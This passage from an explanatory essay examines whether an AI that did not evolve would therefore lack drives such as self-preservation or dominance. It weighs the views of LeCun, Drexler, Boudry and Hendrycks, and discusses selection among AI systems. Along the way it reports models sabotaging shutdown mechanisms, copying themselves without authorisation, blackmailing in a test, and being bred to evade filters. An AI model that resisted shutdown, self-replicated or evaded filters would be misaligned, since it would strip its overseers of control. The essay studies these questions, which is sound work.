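# Why an evolutionary explanation of a trait does not show that an AI would lack it

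## What is the argument that AI lacks human drives because it did not evolve?

The non-evolution argument is that natural selection gave humans some trait, such as the fear of death, the hoarding of resources or the wish to dominate, so an artificial intelligence (AI), which did not evolve, will lack it. Scientists and philosophers use it mostly to answer the worry that a very capable AI would resist shutdown or try to take control from people. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a version in 2015, quoted in Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). The AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, has repeated his own version for years. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate" (Landymore, *Godfather of AI Tells Us to Stop Freaking Out*). A French summary of October 2026, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique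 de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, shows no change in his view.

Natural selection changes a population when its members vary, offspring inherit the variations, and the variations affect who survives and reproduces. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). A feature that spread because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce is an adaptation. Claws are an adaptation, and on the usual account the fear of falling is too. An adaptation that is a motive is an evolved drive. It operates whether or not it serves the organism's current aims, so a skydiver who trusts the parachute completely may still feel terror at the open door.

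### Zador and LeCun's premises

The clearest statement of the argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece that LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote for Scientific American in 2019. The numbered steps below lay out its argument.

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
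2. In living things, natural selection supplied the goals. Intelligence evolved because it helped organisms to survive and propagate, and those aims are hardwired instincts in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. AI systems therefore had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.
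5. The impulse to dominate others comes from the survival instinct, so an AI will not have that impulse either.

Zador and LeCun also explain why people so easily assume that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. Humans descend from often violent primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and have offspring, so intelligence and dominance look like one thing to people. The link might seem less obvious, they suggest, if humans had descended from orangutans or elephants.

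The first premise needs a distinction between final and instrumental goals, which Zador and LeCun do not draw. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For someone saving money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal. It is plausible that intelligence supplies no final goals, but instrumental goals are different, because working out what would help to reach a goal is a large part of what intelligence does. The best-known reply to the argument, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, starts from the point that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. This reflects the more general thesis of instrumental convergence, that some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve a very wide range of final goals.

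### How developers make an AI system

The most recent full version of the argument comes from Eric Drexler, a theorist best known for his work on nanotechnology, and it rests on the details of how developers produce AI. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. Developers choose a loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its training examples, and lower it by gradient descent. For each parameter *w*, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if *w* rose slightly. It then moves *w* a small step the other way:

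new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

After a very large number of such steps, the network performs the task well, although nobody wrote down how to do it. Gradient descent is an optimiser, meaning a process that searches for options that score well on some measure. Natural selection and a chess program's search for its next move are also optimisers.

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in two main stages. They first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text written mostly by humans. Then people or other models rate its answers, and developers adjust its parameters to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely.

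The second stage often uses reinforcement learning, a method that developers also apply to game-playing programs and robots. The agent acts, and a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward. Training then changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, so that the total reward per episode tends to go up. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a coding task. Strictly, "reward" means only a number that determines how the parameters change, although the word suggests something the system enjoys or wants.

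### Drexler's creature frame and resource frame

Drexler (2025) first set out his case in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, published in November. In January 2026 he revised the essay heavily and renamed it *The Resource Frame*, after a contrast that the first version left implicit. The creature frame is the habit of expecting any truly intelligent system to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints. Drexler thinks people have this habit because every intelligence they know came from biological evolution. In the resource frame, AI is a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct. People then ask what they can build with it and how they should organise it, instead of what "the AI" will want.

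Drexler argues that evolution and AI development select for different things. An organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on, so in animals self-preservation comes before every other capacity. Developers keep whatever parameters, designs and training methods do well on tasks, and the training objective contains no term for the system's own persistence. An AI therefore doesn't need to reproduce or last, as an organism must, because people can copy it or start a fresh instance. It can also do nothing between requests without coming to harm. Drexler expects AI systems to show "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one.

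This changes the third premise. Zador and LeCun say that AI does not undergo selection at all, whereas Drexler says that it is selected for something else, chiefly usefulness to humans. He compares the process to the breeding of dogs and cattle. His premise is easier to defend as a description of the industry. He also claims less, because he separates two ways in which a system might come to protect itself. A foundational drive organises everything else in the creature, as survival does in animals. Contingent agency is his term for goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular conditions, among them reinforcement learning, training on human examples and designs that hold a goal in place over time. He expects that better training, design and governance can counter contingent agency, but that foundational drives would be much harder to counter.

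Drexler writes that people who think in the creature frame must show that dangerous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he must show only that some designs stay steerable. This is a fair standard for whether safe designs are possible. But he also makes a claim about what current development produces by default, and that claim needs evidence about the systems that companies actually train.

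### Pinker, Boudry and a stronger version

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, traces megalomania to natural selection in "a certain species of primate" and says it is "not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems". Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, says a desire for self-preservation or dominance can come only from direct programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection", meaning selection with no breeder in charge.

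Edge's short essay *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* states the argument most boldly. Its central claim is that only "a fully Darwinian process of evolution" can give a creature purposes of its own, so an AI built any other way will have only the values its makers choose. On this view, even robot soldiers would only carry out their makers' intentions, and would threaten humanity at large no more than existing weapons do.

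### Three conclusions under one argument

These writers share most of their premises, but they do not all draw the same conclusion, and some of them move from one to another within a page. At least three are in play:

- No reason to expect the trait. The usual explanation of why humans have it does not apply to AI, so nobody has grounds to predict it there. This is a claim about evidence, and it could be true even if some AI turned out to have the trait.
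- No inborn drive. AI will lack any motive that works as an evolved drive does, built in and active whatever the system's current aims.
- No such behaviour. AI will not in fact resist shutdown, gather resources or seize control.

A behaviour can occur without the drive that usually causes it. An actor playing a condemned man can beg for his life without fearing execution. Similarly, an AI could protect itself as a step towards some other goal, or because it learned the pattern from people. To show that AI will not behave in a certain way, one has to rule out every way the behaviour could arise, and evolution is only one of them.

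Pinker's claim is the most modest. In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to enslave their masters, and writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." That supports the view that intelligence alone gives no reason to expect that desire. His phrase "not an inevitable feature" is weaker still, since a trait can be avoidable and still very common.

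Zador and LeCun slide through all three. Their key claim is that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", which only removes one reason to expect such an instinct. The subtitle, possibly written by an editor, changes this to the claim that AI "didn't develop" the instinct. Zador and LeCun also ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answer "It wouldn't". They close by assuring readers that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command".

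LeCun's defence of that last claim has little to do with evolution. In a public exchange after the article appeared, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell raised the example of the coffee robot. LeCun first answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears", which comes close to granting that the robot might protect itself until then. His other answers were about engineering. He said that designers would put safeguards into the objective and add new terms when problems appeared, and that a second machine could neutralise a rogue one. Zador replied that killing the humans who might switch the robot off is a possible solution to its problem but not a natural or likely one. He also agreed that nobody has yet solved the problem of giving machines the right values. Yoshua Bengio,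 another leading AI researcher, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people can handle that problem. The prediction about behaviour therefore depends on how good the designers are, which cannot be determined from the history of human instincts.

Drexler claims that "foundational survival drives don't emerge by default from current ML [machine learning] development". This claim is about inborn drives, and it covers only what current methods produce by default. He explicitly does not extend it to behaviour, so citing him for the prediction that AI will not protect itself is a misreading. In the revised essay, he says that AI systems "can and do" exhibit goal-directed behaviour and that instrumental convergence arguments are "correct given their conditions". He also thinks that the risks of AI development are serious but "differently located", and that making capable AI systems safe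 takes "deliberate design".

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a Human Progress essay on the murderous computer in the film *2001*, Boudry argues that nobody should expect AI to have instincts for self-preservation unless people let it evolve through blind selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, he bases this on two senses of the word "goal". He says an evolved creature's goals are drives that hold in every context and come with a deep impulse to stay alive, while a program's goals are narrow targets with no self behind them. This argument concerns inborn drives, and he concedes more about behaviour. He treats a chatbot's blackmail in a test as role-play, but still thinks such role-play is reason enough to keep today's agents away from people's email and bank accounts.

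Boudry wrote the peer-reviewed paper behind his essays with the philosopher Simon Friederich, and it is more cautious than the essays. According to its abstract, which Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reprints, "it is not clear" that selection among AIs will end up favouring selfish traits. In his 2025 essay, Boudry admits he had always assumed that natural selection was the only way, or at least the most plausible way, to produce selfishness.

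### What depends on the answer

If the argument does support a prediction about behaviour, developers can keep a harmful trait out of an AI by not building it in. LeCun says nearly this in the 2019 exchange, writing that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) held the opposite view. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including self-protection, and he defined these drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

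LeCun's analogy for the worry about AI fits Omohundro's view better than his own. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out. But engineers have to design, fit and test brakes, and a car without them is unsafe even if nobody gave it a wish to crash.

The phrase "not building it in" is also less clear than it sounds when applied to a system that developers train. People who write a program line by line can leave out an instruction, or find it later and delete it. The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares told Persuasion that when a modern AI model threatens a reporter, its makers cannot look up the faulty line and change it, because the model is a vast set of numbers tuned by a training process. Developers choose the data, the objective and the feedback, and find out afterwards how the system behaves.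 A language model's data include what Drexler calls the "mimicry channel", a great mass of writing by and about people who wanted to stay alive.

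## Does the conclusion follow, and what evidence does it leave?

As a deduction, the non-evolution argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If natural selection shapes a creature, the creature has the trait.
2. Natural selection did not shape AI.
3. So AI does not have the trait.

The conclusion does not follow. The first premise covers what happens where selection acts and leaves open what happens elsewhere. Someone could argue in the same way that a thatched house burns if lightning strikes it, that lightning has not struck this one, and that it therefore will not burn. Both premises can be true and a spark from the chimney can still set the roof alight. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, the antecedent being the "if" part of a conditional statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as an example of a formal fallacy, which is an argument whose form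 is faulty whatever its subject.

Zador and LeCun never write the argument out like this, but the subtitle of their Scientific American article comes close: AI "never needed to evolve, so it didn't develop the survival instinct". The argument depends on whether the second claim follows from the first.

### The missing premise

The argument would be valid if we added the premise that only natural selection can produce the trait. That premise is true by definition if the trait is an evolved drive, but it is a large factual claim if the trait is a pattern of behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or gathering resources. Readers can easily accept the premise because it sounds like a definition, and then treat it as an established fact about behaviour.

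To support the factual claim, someone would have to show that the behaviour cannot come from programming, training rewards, human writing or planning.

Boudry already counts direct programming as a second route to the trait, and he warns against using it. In Human Progress, he rejects science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence, because programming in such a drive "can easily lead to dangerous misunderstandings". The premise then becomes that only selection or deliberate programming can produce the trait, so its defenders have to show that developers could not produce it unintentionally.

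Biology cannot show whether the trait would appear without natural selection, because every known organism is a product of selection. In an exchange with Boudry on the Human Progress newsletter, a reader argued that self-preservation does not imply evolution, citing the last universal common ancestor, from which all cells alive today descend and which already kept itself going. Boudry answered that this ancestor was itself very much a product of natural selection. He was surely right, but he could give the same answer about every living thing.

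### When an origin counts as evidence

The argument also comes close to the genetic fallacy, which usually means judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, notes a wider use of the term, for confusing a thing's origins with its nature. The wider use fits better here because the non-evolution argument concerns a trait. People who make the argument use how self-preservation arose in humans to infer where else it can occur.

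Boudry also discusses this fallacy in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He writes that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against bans elsewhere. The history was irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

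Boudry's main point is that a belief's origins often do matter. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously, although the CIA could still be listening. Boudry holds that the history of a belief is irrelevant only when there is solid independent evidence for it. He also says that arguments from origins are never deductively valid.

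Klement adds that a reliable origin supports a belief, but an unreliable one usually does not show that the belief is false. If someone with good eyesight sees the cat on the mat from a few feet away in daylight, the cat is probably there. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so someone who got a belief from one has no good reason to hold it, but the belief may well be true. For the origin to count against the belief, the source would have to be wrong more often than right. The deluded friend's claim is hard to believe because the CIA taps very few people's phones, and his word no longer raises the probability above that low starting point.

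A close parallel in ethics is the evolutionary debunking argument, which is meant to undermine a moral belief by showing that people hold it because of natural selection. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, stresses that such an argument can show that somebody is not justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is "neutral" about whether the attitude is justified, except that it defeats the argument that the attitude must be justified because everybody has it, since everybody would have it even if it were not justified.

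Parfit's remark applies here almost word for word. Humans would want to stay alive whether or not intelligence tends to produce that wish, so their wish is no reason to expect the same in AI. Whether AI will have it is still an open question.

Kahane thinks Parfit gives the explanation too little weight. When a belief rests only on an intuition, and evolution explains the intuition, the believer has no support left. The same is true of anyone whose only reason to expect AI to seek power is that humans do. Boudry finds a good deal of this reasoning in writing about AI risk, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari's line that the "alpha predator" of the AI era is likely to be AI. Boudry is right that such comparisons with evolved creatures are poor evidence of what an AI would want.

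Some people have other grounds for their prediction. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of chatbots in a shutdown test, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that when its writer asked him whether the model in the test has a survival instinct, he replied with a claim about "any sufficiently intelligent agent" that can create subgoals. That claim may be wrong, but the history of human instincts cannot show that it is.

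### Explaining away

Most people who use the non-evolution argument probably mean that the trait is unlikely without selection, not that the argument proves its absence. Probability theory shows how far the argument supports this weaker claim.

The relevant pattern is called explaining away. Suppose the lights go out at home, which makes a blown fuse more likely. If a neighbour then mentions a power cut, a blown fuse becomes less likely again. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* uses this example. How far the probability falls depends on how reliably a power cut puts out the lights, and *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes the limit. If the known cause was certain to produce the effect, the other cause returns to the probability it had before we saw the effect and falls no further, so the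 power cut is no evidence that the fuse is sound.

An invented example applies this to AI. Let G be the hypothesis that capable goal pursuit by itself produces self-preservation, and give G a probability of 0.5 before considering humans. Suppose that an AI shows the trait with probability 0.9 if G is true and 0.1 if it is false. The forecast for AI is then:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Now bring in humans. If G is true, they would show the trait for certain. If G is false, they would show it only if something else had given it to them, and a person who knew no biology might put the chance of that at 0.2. Humans do show the trait. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of G:

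(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

The forecast for AI rises with it:

0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.77

This is the argument "humans have it, so AI will" in its most reasonable form. The same person then learns about natural selection, and learns that selection alone would have given humans the trait. The 0.2 becomes 1, because humans would now show the trait whether G is true or false:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.50

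The forecast also goes back to 0.50, because the evolutionary explanation removes exactly the increase that came from the human example. The explanation defeats the argument from humans to AI, but it isn't evidence that AI will lack the trait.

A sceptic may object that 0.5 is far too high a starting point. Someone who starts with G at 0.1 has a forecast of 0.18 before considering humans, 0.39 after considering them, and 0.18 again after learning about selection. That low final forecast may be sensible, but it is the same as the initial one, so the sceptic needs reasons for it other than the history of our species.

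The example also assumes that selection alone was certain to produce the trait. If the probability was only 0.8, the human case is still slight evidence, and the final forecast is 0.54. Kahane warns that claims to have explained a human attitude by evolution are extremely ambitious, and for some traits the explanation may be weak. It is strong for self-preservation, since even bacteria, which do not plan, swim away from some poisons.

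The forecast could fall below its starting point if learning about selection were itself a reason to doubt G. Cruz and colleagues point out that the usual result can change when causes are correlated, and a defender of the non-evolution argument might claim a correlation here. The defender could argue that if goal pursuit were enough to make creatures protect themselves, they would not have needed a separate fear of death, so the fact that selection produced one suggests that goal pursuit is not enough. If this lowered the probability of G to 0.4, the forecast would drop to 0.42.

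That would be weak evidence of absence, but the order of events counts against it. Zador and LeCun themselves place survival instincts in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, so selection built these instincts long before any creature could work out that staying alive is useful. Humans would therefore have inherited them whether G is true or false.

According to Cruz and colleagues, when one cause explains another away, people usually become less confident in the other cause, but by less than they should. Someone who still expects human drives in AI after hearing the evolutionary explanation may be making this mistake, but concluding that AI will lack those drives is adjusting too far.

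### Evidence that would lower the forecast

The forecast should fall if people find systems that pursue goals capably and lack the trait even though it would serve them. In the invented example, a single AI of this kind reduces G from 0.5 to 0.1:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

One good observation of an artificial system lowers the forecast for the next AI to 0.18, provided that the two systems are not near-copies of each other. No account of human evolution can lower the forecast in this way.

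Observations that would test G are harder to find than they seem. Boudry points out that no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver mate. This is a fair reply to the claim that skill at a task always brings self-preservation. But a chess engine searches only through moves on the board. It cannot represent a reboot or act to prevent one, so it would not resist whether G were true or false.

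In the exchange with readers, Boudry also imagined an intelligent drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up, and asked where its instinct for self-preservation was. The reader replied that the drone has to preserve itself until it reaches the target. Once it is there, survival no longer serves its goal, so its self-destruction is not evidence against G. Boudry answered that the drone would not care about being switched off if someone overruled its instructions. This imagined case shows only that such a design is conceivable. A real drone that could have prevented a shutdown, but let it happen at the cost of its mission, would be evidence against G.

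Boudry's essay also describes today's language models as completely indifferent to shutdown. Another reader replied by citing experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems. Several of the thirteen models tested sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and behavior varied widely between models.

Pinker offers the right kind of example for the drive to dominate. Boudry quotes him as saying that we know one highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." If many women had goals that conquest would have served, had the means to attempt it, and did not, this is evidence against the idea that intelligence and goals alone lead to conquest. The strength of that evidence depends on how often women had the means. The example provides no similar evidence about self-preservation because, as Boudry adds in a footnote, women have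 that instinct as much as anyone.

### Who has to prove what?

A defender can accept all of this and still say that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts the drive. Boudry and Friederich, describing the optimists' case, write that there is "no reason to suppose" that AI will develop human-like drives for dominance and selfishness. Speaking for himself in his 2026 essay, Boudry writes that there is "no reason to assume" that future AIs will have the overarching goals of evolved agents. If nobody has shown that an AI would protect itself, it may seem natural to presume that it would not.

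A burden of proof settles who has to produce evidence and what everyone should do until they have it, but it isn't itself evidence about the question. Where the burden falls usually depends on which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts presume innocence because they would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one. Drug regulators, by contrast, require a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

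Even if those who predict the drive bear the burden of proof and fail to meet it, the forecast only returns to what it was before they made their case. Their failure does not establish Zador and LeCun's "It wouldn't," which is itself a prediction and needs its own support. It is also no longer true that nobody has offered a reason to expect the drive. Russell's coffee robot argument gives one, good or bad, and Boudry treats it as a reason, since he spends much of his essay arguing against it.

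Drexler's claim in *The Resource Frame* that the burden is "asymmetric" is more careful, because his opponents need a claim about "all" and he needs only a claim about "some". The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in an essay on Read the Sequences. Among all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, he argues, a claim about every mind has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has some feature has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* likewise calls a universal claim about all possible AIs much more dubious than a claim about at least one.

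This counts against Hinton's sentence about "any sufficiently intelligent agent", which a single clear exception would refute, and equally against the premise that no AI will protect itself unless it evolved. The number of possible minds is also a poor guide to how common a trait will be in practice, because developers do not pick designs at random.

Which side has the easier task depends on the question. Drexler does if we ask only whether steerable designs are possible, because one example would be enough. But if we ask whether every capable AI that companies build will stay under control, the optimist has the harder task, because a single failure makes the answer no. Drexler could reply that steerable systems can help make other AI safe, as he also holds. If they could reliably contain the rest, a few good designs would do much to keep AI under control. But that is a further claim about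 what such systems can do, and it isn't supported by the fact that a claim about some AIs is easier to prove than a claim about all of them.

Drexler's standard is also stricter than the best-known version of the view he opposes requires. He complains, with some justification, that many writers apply instrumental convergence to any sufficiently intelligent system, when it covers only systems that actually pursue final goals. But the passage he quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its standard form, claims only that certain instrumental goals are useful "for a wide range of final plans and a wide range of situations". A few steerable designs do not refute that claim, because it allows for exceptions.

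## Are AI systems free of selection?

The second premise of the non-evolution argument is that natural selection did not shape AI. People have doubted this almost since Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler speculated that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Boudry and Friederich quote him, along with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said more recently that if people program very capable AI badly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. If Butler and Sutskever are right, the second premise is false, and the argument fails whether or not its conclusion follows from its premises.

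### Hendrycks's case

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the fullest argument that AI does evolve. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI development meets each of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

- Variation: companies, armies and private users will adapt AI agents to their own needs, so the agents will differ in their goals, their picture of the world and their ability to plan.
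- Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: developers copy and adjust existing models, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before.
- Differential fitness: some models win customers and imitators, and others disappear.

Selection does not require parents and offspring. Web browsers have neither, but a design can still spread from one company's browser to a rival's. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which is built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

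Hendrycks supports the extension beyond biology with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a trait, which contains no reference to genes. If successors resemble their predecessors exactly, it reduces to:

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

Fitness here means the number of successors. The covariance is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Suppose that four chatbots are on sale, of which two flatter their users (trait = 1) and two do not (trait = 0). Each flatterer becomes the basis for three later models, and each of the others for one. Average fitness is 2. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait, minus the product of the two averages:

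(3 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5

The average for flattery therefore rises by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. A direct count gives the same average, since six of the eight successors flatter.

The calculation is the same whether a predator, a dog breeder or a purchasing department determines the number of successors. Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will change a population of AIs, but not whether it will make them more or less selfish, because the conditions don't determine the sign of the covariance between selfishness and number of successors.

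Hendrycks therefore needs another premise, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and will do so among AIs. His evidence from nature includes male lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals and so leave more cubs of their own. For AI he relies on competition. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally do better, and companies that insist on the stricter rule will lose ground to those that don't.

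Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also counts an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems if those systems are harder to understand. Zador and LeCun could accept that AI will be selfish in this sense, since such an AI might have no wish to survive or dominate. Hendrycks also predicts self-preservation, but the reason he gives in his main scenario is that agents can achieve their goals only if they continue to function. Russell's coffee robot example uses the same reasoning, which would apply even to a system with no evolutionary history.

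### Boudry and Friederich's answer

In their Philosophical Studies paper, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that the conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them while working very differently from evolution in the wild.

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical cases of natural selection lie in one region of this space. Most computer viruses lie outside that region because they multiply but do not mutate.

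AI is far from a typical case of selection in several ways. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow freely from rival product lines. Engineers also make large leaps and sometimes start again from scratch. Most important, intelligent agents direct the process by designing many of the variants and choosing which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because even if the variants were random, the people choosing would still determine what the process selects for.

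Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes deliberate breeding, to argue that natural selection applies to AI, but he relies on the effects of blind selection, with no breeder in charge, to argue that it produces selfishness. In an appendix, Hendrycks says he ignores the distinction because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it has little bearing on whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is crucial for predicting traits.

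Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison. A population is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Humans control the reproduction of house cats only partly, since most cats choose their own mates, but they fully control that of many dog breeds. People have bred these dogs for meekness and obedience, often killing dogs that attacked humans or preventing them from breeding. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between aggression and fitness was negative. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of which systems it copied.

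Hendrycks's point about competition is harder to answer, because a market can produce results that none of its members wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and states competed. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and accidents were expensive. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These examples refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. They are weaker evidence about AI, as Boudry and Friederich partly concede, because nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in far more ways.

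AI systems are also opaque to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders managed for millennia without knowing about DNA. But they mention that breeding sometimes made crops poisonous, as with some potato varieties. A grower who chooses potatoes by size and yield selects with foresight, but may still get a toxin he never looked for.

Boudry and Friederich's conclusion is conditional. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Blind selection could then act on them, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger. They also suggest that very intelligent AIs that escaped human control might plan their own successors, in which case selection would still not be blind. But a selector with foresight keeps out only the traits it does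 not want, and an AI choosing its successors might want different things from its makers.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They write that in ecosystems even very simple self-copying systems reliably evolve to cheat, deceive and manipulate others, or to live off them as parasites. One of their examples is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing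 time.

Boudry and Friederich draw almost the same distinction, between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides disagree about how safe breeding is and how close AI development has come to being an ecosystem.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. A figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the reason. Breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction, whereas developers will select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control. The caption makes animal breeding sound more neutral than it was, since breeders also favoured tame animals, but they did not need animals that could understand their plans.

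Boudry argued in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program considers only moves on a board. A general agent that gets better at writing software and understanding people also gains some of the skills it would need to evade their control.

Boudry answers another objection better. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had pointed out that when developers publish a model's parameters, anyone can easily copy and modify the model, so many different users shape which versions spread. They thought this looked more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replied that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate breeders, many of whom followed no plan. He argued that if the people who select AI want different things, it is less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish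 type.

Different selectors may still apply some of the same pressures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry gave engagement, virality and the evasion of filters as examples. Boudry answered that humans would then be breeding AI for traits they value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that the harm would come from human intentions. This may settle who is to blame, but it does not change which traits we should expect AI to develop. A spammer who keeps whichever version gets past the filters is selecting for the ability to evade control, even though he is choosing deliberately.

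The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that improves its own coding ability. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is useful. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry saw it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagreed, pointing out that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. That makes it a breeder scenario by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's own definition.

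In *Reply to Boudry*, which answers his commentary in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted, and others in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

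The replication experiments bear directly on the premise because they suggest that AI systems can copy themselves, which is one ingredient of evolution. But Müller and colleagues say that this behaviour is "not yet a consequence of evolution". If every copy is identical, selection cannot favour one over another, which is why most computer viruses are a marginal case. An ecosystem would also need copies that vary, pass on their variations and last for many generations without anyone removing them.

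Nobody in the exchange says how much unsupervised copying would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem scenario. In a further letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction useful but say it will be difficult to use in governance until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

### Evolving around the breeder's test

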